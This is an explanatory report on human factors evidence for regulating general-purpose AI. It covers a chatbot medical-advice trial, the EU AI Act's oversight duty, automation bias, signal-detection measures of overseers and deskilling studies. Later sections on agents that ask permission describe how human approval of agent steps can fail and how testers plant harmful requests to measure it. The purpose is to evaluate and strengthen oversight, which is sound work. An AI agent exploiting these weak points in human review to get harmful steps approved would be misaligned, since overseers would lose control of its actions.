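# Human factors evidence in the regulation of general-purpose AI and AGI

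## What human factors research is and how AI is regulated

Human factors research, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with machines and organisations. Practitioners use it to design equipment, jobs and procedures that people can work with safely and well. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars already ask manufacturers for human factors evidence. Laws on artificial intelligence have begun to impose duties that depend on such evidence, including the European Union's requirement for human oversight of certain AI systems, but they mostly do not specify what evidence would show compliance.

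*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of chatbots as medical advisers. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK short written scenarios and asked them to imagine falling ill. Each participant chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Some used a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot), either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

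Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

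The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many participants failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate than those suggestions.

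These data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are long out of date. Newer models would very likely score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether people using them would do better too. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. But a regulator deciding in 2024 whether such a product should advise the public could have looked at the 94.9% or the 34.5%, and the two figures would have supported opposite decisions. Regulators therefore need to decide what to demand to know about users, such as who they are, what they will tell the system, and what they will do with its answer.

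### What counts as evidence about people

*Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE)* (Graf, 2021) describes the discipline on behalf of the International Ergonomics Association. Human factors studies the whole system, including people, tools, tasks, and the organisation and culture around them, and aims to improve both human well-being and system performance. Graf treats this breadth as essential. Perfecting the feedback a machine gives its operator will not make work efficient if a bad shift system keeps the operator exhausted, and on Graf's account, someone who studies the feedback but ignores the shifts is not doing human factors.

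Practitioners also try to limit the gap between how people actually work and how others imagine they work. Graf says these others include designers, managers and lawmakers.

The evidence comes from several kinds of study. A controlled experiment, whether in a laboratory or online like the chatbot trial, can assign people at random and so isolate a cause, though participants in that trial had imaginary illnesses and did not have to decide under the stress of real symptoms. Field observation shows what people do in their ordinary work, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Simulators let researchers stage emergencies that they could not stage for real. In a user test, people similar to a product's future users try it out while observers record where they go wrong. Accident investigators work backwards from harm that has already happened, so their evidence is realistic but usually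 limited to a single case.

One such case is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which killed 87 people. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the autopilot could hold either a chosen angle of descent or a chosen vertical speed, and the same small window displayed the target for both. Depending on the mode, "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. Investigators could not prove that the pilots had mixed up the modes, but they judged it highly probable. They thought a fault in the control unit was very improbable.

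The accident report, available on the FAA's website (FAA, 2022), includes a synthesis of flight simulator research and a passage on the certification of the A320's ergonomics. The Commission of Investigation (online text, 2022) recommended that the display show the target unambiguously in the units pilots use, and later displays show "-3300". The original display already had a label for the active mode next to the number, and a special certification condition already called for such an indication. Neither the label nor the condition guaranteed that a crew preoccupied with lining up on the runway would notice the mode. The two pilots had also never flown together before and hardly communicated. Graf insists on considering the whole system in order to catch problems like this.

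Bean and colleagues tried two tests that a regulator might use in place of studies with real users. They first scored their models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and found several cases in which a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also did badly in different scenarios from real people, and for naming conditions the two sets of results were unrelated. This was one study, and a better simulation might do better, but a regulator relying on this one would have overrated the product and missed the scenarios in which real users did badly.

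### Usability, context of use, intended purpose and use error

The standard definition of usability comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a system, product or service to reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness means accuracy and completeness. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort, money and materials spent. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, mental and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. A station ticket machine is usable for a commuter if she gets the right ticket quickly and without annoyance, but the same machine may not be usable for a tourist. Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, so it can't be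 determined by examining the machine alone.

The context of use is the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment includes the social and organisational setting as well as the physical one. Reading a phone map at a kitchen table is a different context of use from reading it while cycling in the rain with gloves on.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A bathroom scale, for example, is intended for weighing people. Standing on it with a suitcase before a flight is a different use, but one that any maker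 could predict. The Act calls this kind of use reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. For example, a cook might light the wrong burner because the knobs are in a row while the burners are in a square. A burner that fails to light is a malfunction and does not count as a use error. ISO adapted the definition from a standard for medical devices, and prefers "use error" to the older term "user error" because the older term blames the user before anyone has examined the design.

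The AI Act defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose. Unlike ISO's definition of usability, this definition includes people only if the provider's description of that purpose mentions them.

A usable system is not necessarily safe. ISO lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome of use, and counts harm to bystanders as well as to users. Ease of use may add to the danger, because a chatbot that answers anything in fluent prose within seconds gives its user little reason to stop and check. In the chatbot trial, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, although typing the question was equally easy for both. Another participant justified a decision by saying that the AI had seemed confident. These anecdotes illustrate what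 over-reliance would look like, but they do not establish that ease of use causes it.

Under a strict reading of the ISO definition, a system that misleads a user is not usable, because she has not reached her goal effectively. In practice, though, a user who believes everything the system produces will get a perfect score if the system is correct on every task in the test. Testers who want to find over-reliance have to include tasks on which the system is wrong.

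### General-purpose AI and AGI

The chatbots in these examples are general-purpose AI. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software, as an example of a system.

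Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Legislators seldom use the term. The AI Act's list of 68 definitions does not include AGI in either the original or the amended version given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. A rare exception is the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain, it requires a steering committee through which senior Pentagon officials will make policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI. According to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The provision places no duties on AI developers.

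The silence is partly due to disagreement about what AGI is. "Most cognitive tasks" could mean exam questions or whole jobs, the comparison could be with an average adult or an expert, and the phrase doesn't specify how reliable the system has to be. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities in February 2026 as "jagged": leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still made mistakes counting the objects in a picture. At that time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Someone may already call this AGI if they judge a system by the hardest thing it can do, but not if they judge it by the easiest thing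 it gets wrong. An inspector cannot check a product against a term with no agreed meaning, though human factors researchers have still asked for a role in preparing for AGI.

### The AI Act and the force of its rules

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems, with nine banned practices at the top and, below them, high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, rating credit and assisting in surgery. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August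 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers, such as machinery or medical devices. The high-risk rules include the duty of human oversight. Some of the Act's duties fall on the deployer, the person or body using a system under its own authority. The term excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone at home asking a chatbot about a headache is not a deployer.

Rules also differ in force, as the Strasbourg aircraft illustrates. It had no ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew to terrain ahead. The International Civil Aviation Organization had made the device a standard for new large aircraft in 1979. France, whose own trials had produced many false alarms, thought it should be at most a recommended practice and gave notice of an exception. French law therefore did not require the device, and the airline had not yet fitted it to its A320s. The FAA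 lists its absence alongside the rate of descent and the poor communication between the pilots.

In the EU, the AI Act is binding law. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to turn a legal requirement into specifications. Following a standard is voluntary, but under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to one cited in the EU's Official Journal receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law assumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product must show that it falls short. The content of a standard therefore matters, because a provider can gain the presumption with little evidence about users if the standard requires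 little.

A code of practice is weaker. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary text written by independent experts and signed by providers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by adhering to it, but they get no presumption of conformity. Guidance is weaker still. The Commission says its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models are not legally binding, but they reflect its reading of the Act and will guide enforcement, so a provider would be unwise to ignore them.

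Most of the standards do not exist yet. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, including one on human oversight, in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. For now, a company has only the wording of the Act to work out what evidence about people would satisfy the duty of human oversight.

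## How well people supervise and rely on AI

A duty of human oversight is based on the assumption that someone watching an AI system can notice when it goes wrong and correct the problem in time. Researchers questioned that assumption long before modern AI, mostly in work on process plants and cockpits.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of why human supervision of automation often fails. She studied industrial plants where computers had taken over control from human operators. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which means checking that the system is working and taking over when it is not. Bainbridge argued that automation can make these remaining tasks harder because it takes away the easy work that kept operators informed and in practice.

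### Why supervisors miss failures

The most basic problem is vigilance. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, and asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. Having operators keep a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

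An alert person can also let an error through. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output. Suppose a clerk checks a system's first 200 answers and finds them all correct. Because checking takes effort and has never turned up an error, the clerk checks the next answers less carefully and misses a wrong one. The error may be one of omission, where the person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, or one of commission, where the person follows a wrong recommendation. The EU's AI Act mentions the bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

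Supervisors also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who control a process by hand build this awareness as they work. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching lacks that awareness when the alarm sounds. The crew near Strasbourg probably didn't know one crucial fact, which mode their autopilot was in.

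Taking over from automation is slow because the supervisor has to notice the alarm, find out what state the system is in, work out what has failed, choose a response and carry it out. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until the system can no longer compensate. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown acceptable if a process can run for several minutes while the operator thinks. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. She said engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

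Operators also lose skill when they don't practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the correction. Operators usually take over when something unusual is happening, so takeovers demand more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge also noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

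Companies often install automation because it makes better decisions than people do, and then ask people to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" for the human monitor. An operator who can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, however much practice they have had.

Later experiments looked at how these problems grow with the degree of automation. With increasing automation, a medical system might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment itself. By 2014, researchers had pooled 18 experiments from several fields, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when the automation failed and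 people had to take over manually (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall. These problems seemed most likely to appear when a system chose actions as well as analysing information.

Individual experiments disagreed, and several found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. Driving research is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others in which their mental workload was about the same as in manual driving. A regulator can therefore use Bainbridge's account to decide what to test for, but not to predict how large the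 problem will be in a given product.

### Measuring an overseer

An overseer who flags every output will catch every error, but her flags won't help anyone tell wrong outputs from right ones. Measuring oversight therefore requires both the hit rate (H), which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of right outputs that she flags.

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, turns these two numbers into a measure of ability and a measure of caution. It assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of being wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to pick a threshold and flag whatever exceeds it. The measures are:

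d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two groups of impressions. When d′ is zero, the overseer flags right and wrong outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. The second measure, c, is the position of the threshold. A positive value means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative value means she flags readily.

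In an invented case, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the overseer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. She catches 12 errors, misses 8 and raises 49 false alarms (5% of the 980 correct outputs). Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.90 and her response bias (c) is about 0.70. Only 12 of her 61 flags are correct, although she wrongly flags just 5% of the correct outputs.

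Her employer would like her to catch 16 errors. She could do so by becoming more suspicious or by getting better at telling right from wrong, and the two have very different costs:

| Overseer | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 49 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Same ability, lower threshold | 16 | 142 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Better ability | 16 | 49 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

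An overseer's value also depends on what happens after she flags an output. Suppose the outputs are yes-or-no decisions and the first overseer reverses every one she flags. She corrects 12 errors and creates 49 new ones, so the number of right decisions falls from 980 without her to 943 with her. She is still worth having if letting an error through does more than about four times as much harm as wrongly reversing a good decision. If a flag leads only to a second check, false alarms take time but do not create errors, and the case for having her is much stronger.

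The model is a simplification. It assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, and a tired overseer's threshold may drift during the day. But it shows why neither a hit rate nor an accuracy figure alone can establish that oversight works.

### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

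In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what an overseer does. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If this is right, overseers are least useful where the AI most outperforms them, which is also where employers have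 the most reason to use AI.

Most of those systems predate chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022–23. That might have meant the problem was fading, but a newer review found a loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and used AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

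The second figure is based on 171 results, because few experimenters measured how the AI performed alone. Those who did may have chosen unusual tasks. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, and they accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag well behind the newest models. Still, an almost entirely different set of studies, on a different kind of AI, showed the same pattern as the first analysis.

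These averages mix accuracy, speed and quality, and they give serious errors no more weight than trivial ones, so they are not enough to conclude that human oversight does more harm than good. An overseer's purpose may be to catch rare disasters, even if average performance suffers. According to *Confirmation bias*, however, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would help with cases unlike anything in the AI's training data, and found on three hard tasks that human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone.

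### Can overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how human oversight affects discrimination, a harm that people are explicitly meant to prevent under the AI Act. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

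The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first decided alone. The second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of model they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

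In a study that EU Policy Lab (2025) summarises for the Commission, professionals followed a fair AI model and a generic one to the same extent. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model professionals discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The summary concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

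The professionals did not follow either model closely, which suggests this was not automation bias. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the model's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion. They often overruled the models, partly to suit their own preferences, but they did so no more often when the model was discriminatory. A regulator who counted overrides could have taken them as a sign of independent judgement, even though they gave very little protection against discrimination.

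Each applicant in the experiment was a row of six characteristics on a screen, whereas real recruiters know more and have more at stake. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because no group used the generic model without a warning. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

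### Does using AI erode skill?

An overseer must be able to judge a case without the AI's help. Colonoscopy offers a rare chance to measure whether that ability declines. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

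Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

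The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

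The examinations that did use AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also lower than the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. This result is hard to interpret because randomised trials had found that AI raises detection. Patients or working conditions in the second period may have made adenomas harder to find with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group were already performing worse than usual.

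Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Across 5,013 examinations, they measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was taken away. After adjustment, the last figure was no different from the first. Experienced doctors stayed at about 27% to 28% in all three periods. The researchers found no lasting loss or gain in skill.

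Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Because the Polish doctors regularly practised without AI, their decline, if it was real, probably came more from reduced effort or attention than from unused skills, and an occasional AI-free day might not prevent it. But the Norwegian study used a different measure of detection, and some of its less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase.

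Evidence elsewhere is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors. So far, regulators have good reason to ask for monitoring of how overseers perform without AI, but not to assume that this performance will decline.

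### Which remedies help people detect errors?

The usual remedies are warnings, explanations, training, forced delays and accountability. In signal detection theory, a remedy can improve overseers' ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (d′) if it gives them information about which outputs are wrong, but if it only makes them more or less suspicious in general, it shifts their threshold for flagging an output (c). Most of the evidence can't directly show which effect a remedy has, because the meta-analyses report overall performance without separating hits from false alarms.

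A general warning that AI makes mistakes belongs in the second group. At best it would move the invented overseer to the second row of the table, with 16 errors caught and 142 false alarms. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment seems not to have achieved even that, since the professionals relied equally on the fair model and the one they had heard might discriminate. A specific warning could do more, because an overseer who knows that a system often misreads handwritten dates, for example, knows to check them. Displaying the AI's confidence in each answer should in principle work in the same way, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their 2024 analysis.

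The evidence on explanations is the most mixed. The same analysis found that they made no significant difference, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. That improvement is relative to people working alone, and it doesn't show that people became better at rejecting wrong outputs. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Their article also gives cases where oversight worked, including child welfare staff who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

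Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. When people working with AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its range of uncertainty included zero.

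Feedback may help overseers use an AI's explanations. An explanation can show which features of an image the AI relied on, for example, and feedback teaches the overseer which of those features go with mistakes. Without feedback, a plausible explanation of a wrong answer may simply persuade her. But none of these experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the papers that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary only feedback.

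Their result also suggests that training should include practice on real cases, including some the AI got wrong, with the correct answers revealed afterwards. This could raise d′, whereas a lecture on automation bias is only a general warning. Bainbridge similarly thought that operators given only classroom instruction would probably not understand or remember much of it. She recommended simulators, or a short period of manual control in every shift, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Feedback is also hard to get in many of the jobs where the law requires oversight. For example, a recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected candidate would have done.

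Forced delay is the least tested measure here. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think for themselves before they accept an answer, as a subject for future studies. A delay can help if the overseer has something to check and uses the time to check it. If she has only the AI's answer and a greyed-out button, she will probably just wait. Requiring an action does not guarantee attention, as with Bainbridge's operators, who logged numbers they had not taken in.

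Accountability by itself should mostly shift an overseer's threshold for flagging errors. Overseers have a reason to flag more if they are blamed for missed errors, and less if they are blamed for delays. Accountability can raise d′, their ability to tell errors from correct outputs, only if they respond by checking more carefully and have the means to do so. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had money at stake in their choices and still earned no more with AI than without it.

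Giving people and AI separate parts of a task may be more promising than any of these. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work this way did better than those that did not, including when measured against the better of the person or the AI working alone. The researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments, since tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. If the finding holds up, a company might get better results by giving a person the parts of a decision that she judges well than by asking her to review all of it.

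### AI agents that ask for permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for approval before certain steps. This makes the user an overseer in the sense used in the model of oversight, but one whose task is to refuse harmful requests rather than flag wrong outputs.

The approval rate is the easiest measure for a company to record, but a high rate doesn't prove that users click "yes" without reading, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect overseer would approve 98% of the 1,000 requests. The overseer from the earlier example would refuse 12 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones, and so approve 93.9%. Someone who refused 61 requests at random would have the same approval rate, but would stop only about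 one harmful request on average.

A rise in approvals as users gain experience is just as ambiguous. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or they may have learned which ones are harmless and so raise fewer false alarms. They may also have learned to give clearer instructions, so that the agent proposes fewer harmful steps. Suppose the overseer still stops 12 harmful requests but now refuses only 1% of harmless ones. Her oversight has improved, and her approval rate rises to about 98%. If instead her ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays the same, but she becomes so trusting that she stops only four harmful requests, her approval rate rises to about 99%.

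Experienced users may also supervise differently. Someone who knows an agent well might let it perform a whole class of actions without asking, watch it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. The log of approval requests would then omit those actions, so the interruptions would be better evidence of oversight. This approach can be sensible, but it brings back the problems of staying vigilant and taking over quickly. A user who interrupts an agent after two hundred edits has to work out what it has done before she can fix anything.

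To measure oversight properly, a tester has to know which requests are harmful. One way is to plant harmful requests in realistic sessions and count how many harmful and harmless requests users refuse. This takes many planted requests. If users stop 12 of 20, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 200 planted requests and the same 60% result, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. But keeping harmful requests as rare as in the example, at 1 in 50, would then require 10,000 requests in all. Planting them more densely would save time but make the test easier than real use, because people who keep running into trouble stay alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it.

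A company could also reduce the number of requests users review by having a second automated system approve routine ones and forward only doubtful ones. In the running example, this filter might forward 100 requests, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. About one in six requests the user sees would then be harmful, which is often enough to make careful reading worthwhile. The filter would approve the other four harmful requests without any human seeing them. The user's hit rate would not reveal these misses, so the company would need to test the filter separately and keep testing it as the agent changes.

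## How regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars use tests with people

Testing an overseer properly requires planted errors, many participants and a company willing to pay for both. Medical device makers already run similar tests because regulators expect them. If mistakes in using a new device could cause serious harm, the manufacturer normally has to watch representative users handle the finished product and report what went wrong. Aviation authorities want comparable evidence about pilots, and car regulators have started to set rules on how vehicles keep drivers attentive.

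### The medical device procedure

Medical device manufacturers work mainly from two documents. The first is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020), a standard better known as IEC 62366-1. If a manufacturer follows it, the device's usability is presumed acceptable for safety unless objective evidence, such as problems after the device goes on sale, shows otherwise. The second, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), contains recommendations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They are not binding, and a company can take another approach if it still satisfies the law.

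The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Emergo by UL reports in its summary, *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), that the core expectations for testing stayed the same. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists the changes as new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a report template.

The ID-Cap, a "digital pill" that records whether patients take their medicine, went through the process. A sensor in the capsule sends a radio signal from the stomach to a reader that the patient wears on a cord, and the reader passes the record to a phone app and to the clinic. *A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting* (Baumgartner, Buffkin and colleagues, 2021) describes the final test with patients. The researchers worked either for the manufacturer or for the firm that hosted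 the test, but an outside recruiter found the patients, none of whom had ties to the manufacturer.

The manufacturer begins by describing the users, uses and settings in detail. Diabetes, for example, can cause poor eyesight or numb fingers, and the FDA wants manufacturers either to design for such limitations or to state on the label what abilities a user needs. The setting may be dim, noisy or full of other alarms. The ID-Cap had three groups of users (patients, clinicians and system administrators), and the patients would mostly use it at home.

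Next, the manufacturer lists what users must do and what harm could follow if they get it wrong. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm, including worse medical care, if someone does it incorrectly or not at all. The FDA tells manufacturers to judge tasks by the severity of the harm more than by its probability, because it is very hard to estimate how often people will make a mistake that nobody has seen yet. For the ID-Cap, the most important tasks were those that might affect whether a patient takes a capsule or another medicine. For example, a patient who sees no confirmation in the app might take a second dose.

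A single task can lead to several kinds of harm. *Validating the Safe and Effective Use of a Neurorehabilitation System (InTandem)* (Smayda, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that plays rhythmic music to help stroke survivors walk. Setting the volume too high may hurt the user's ears or drown out an approaching car, while setting it too low may cause her to miss the instructions and get no benefit from the therapy.

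The analysis only partly covers misuse. The IEC standard separates use errors from "abnormal use", meaning deliberate acts, such as sabotage or reckless disregard of safety information, that the manufacturer cannot reasonably prevent through the design. Manufacturers can use the standard's process to identify abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce its risks.

The manufacturer then tests early versions and redesigns them. Baumgartner and colleagues report only the final test, but InTandem's developers involved 70 stroke survivors in two rounds of earlier research. The developers learned that the clips holding the sensors to the user's shoes took too much hand strength and fine control, and that the "pause" and "skip" buttons needed improvement.

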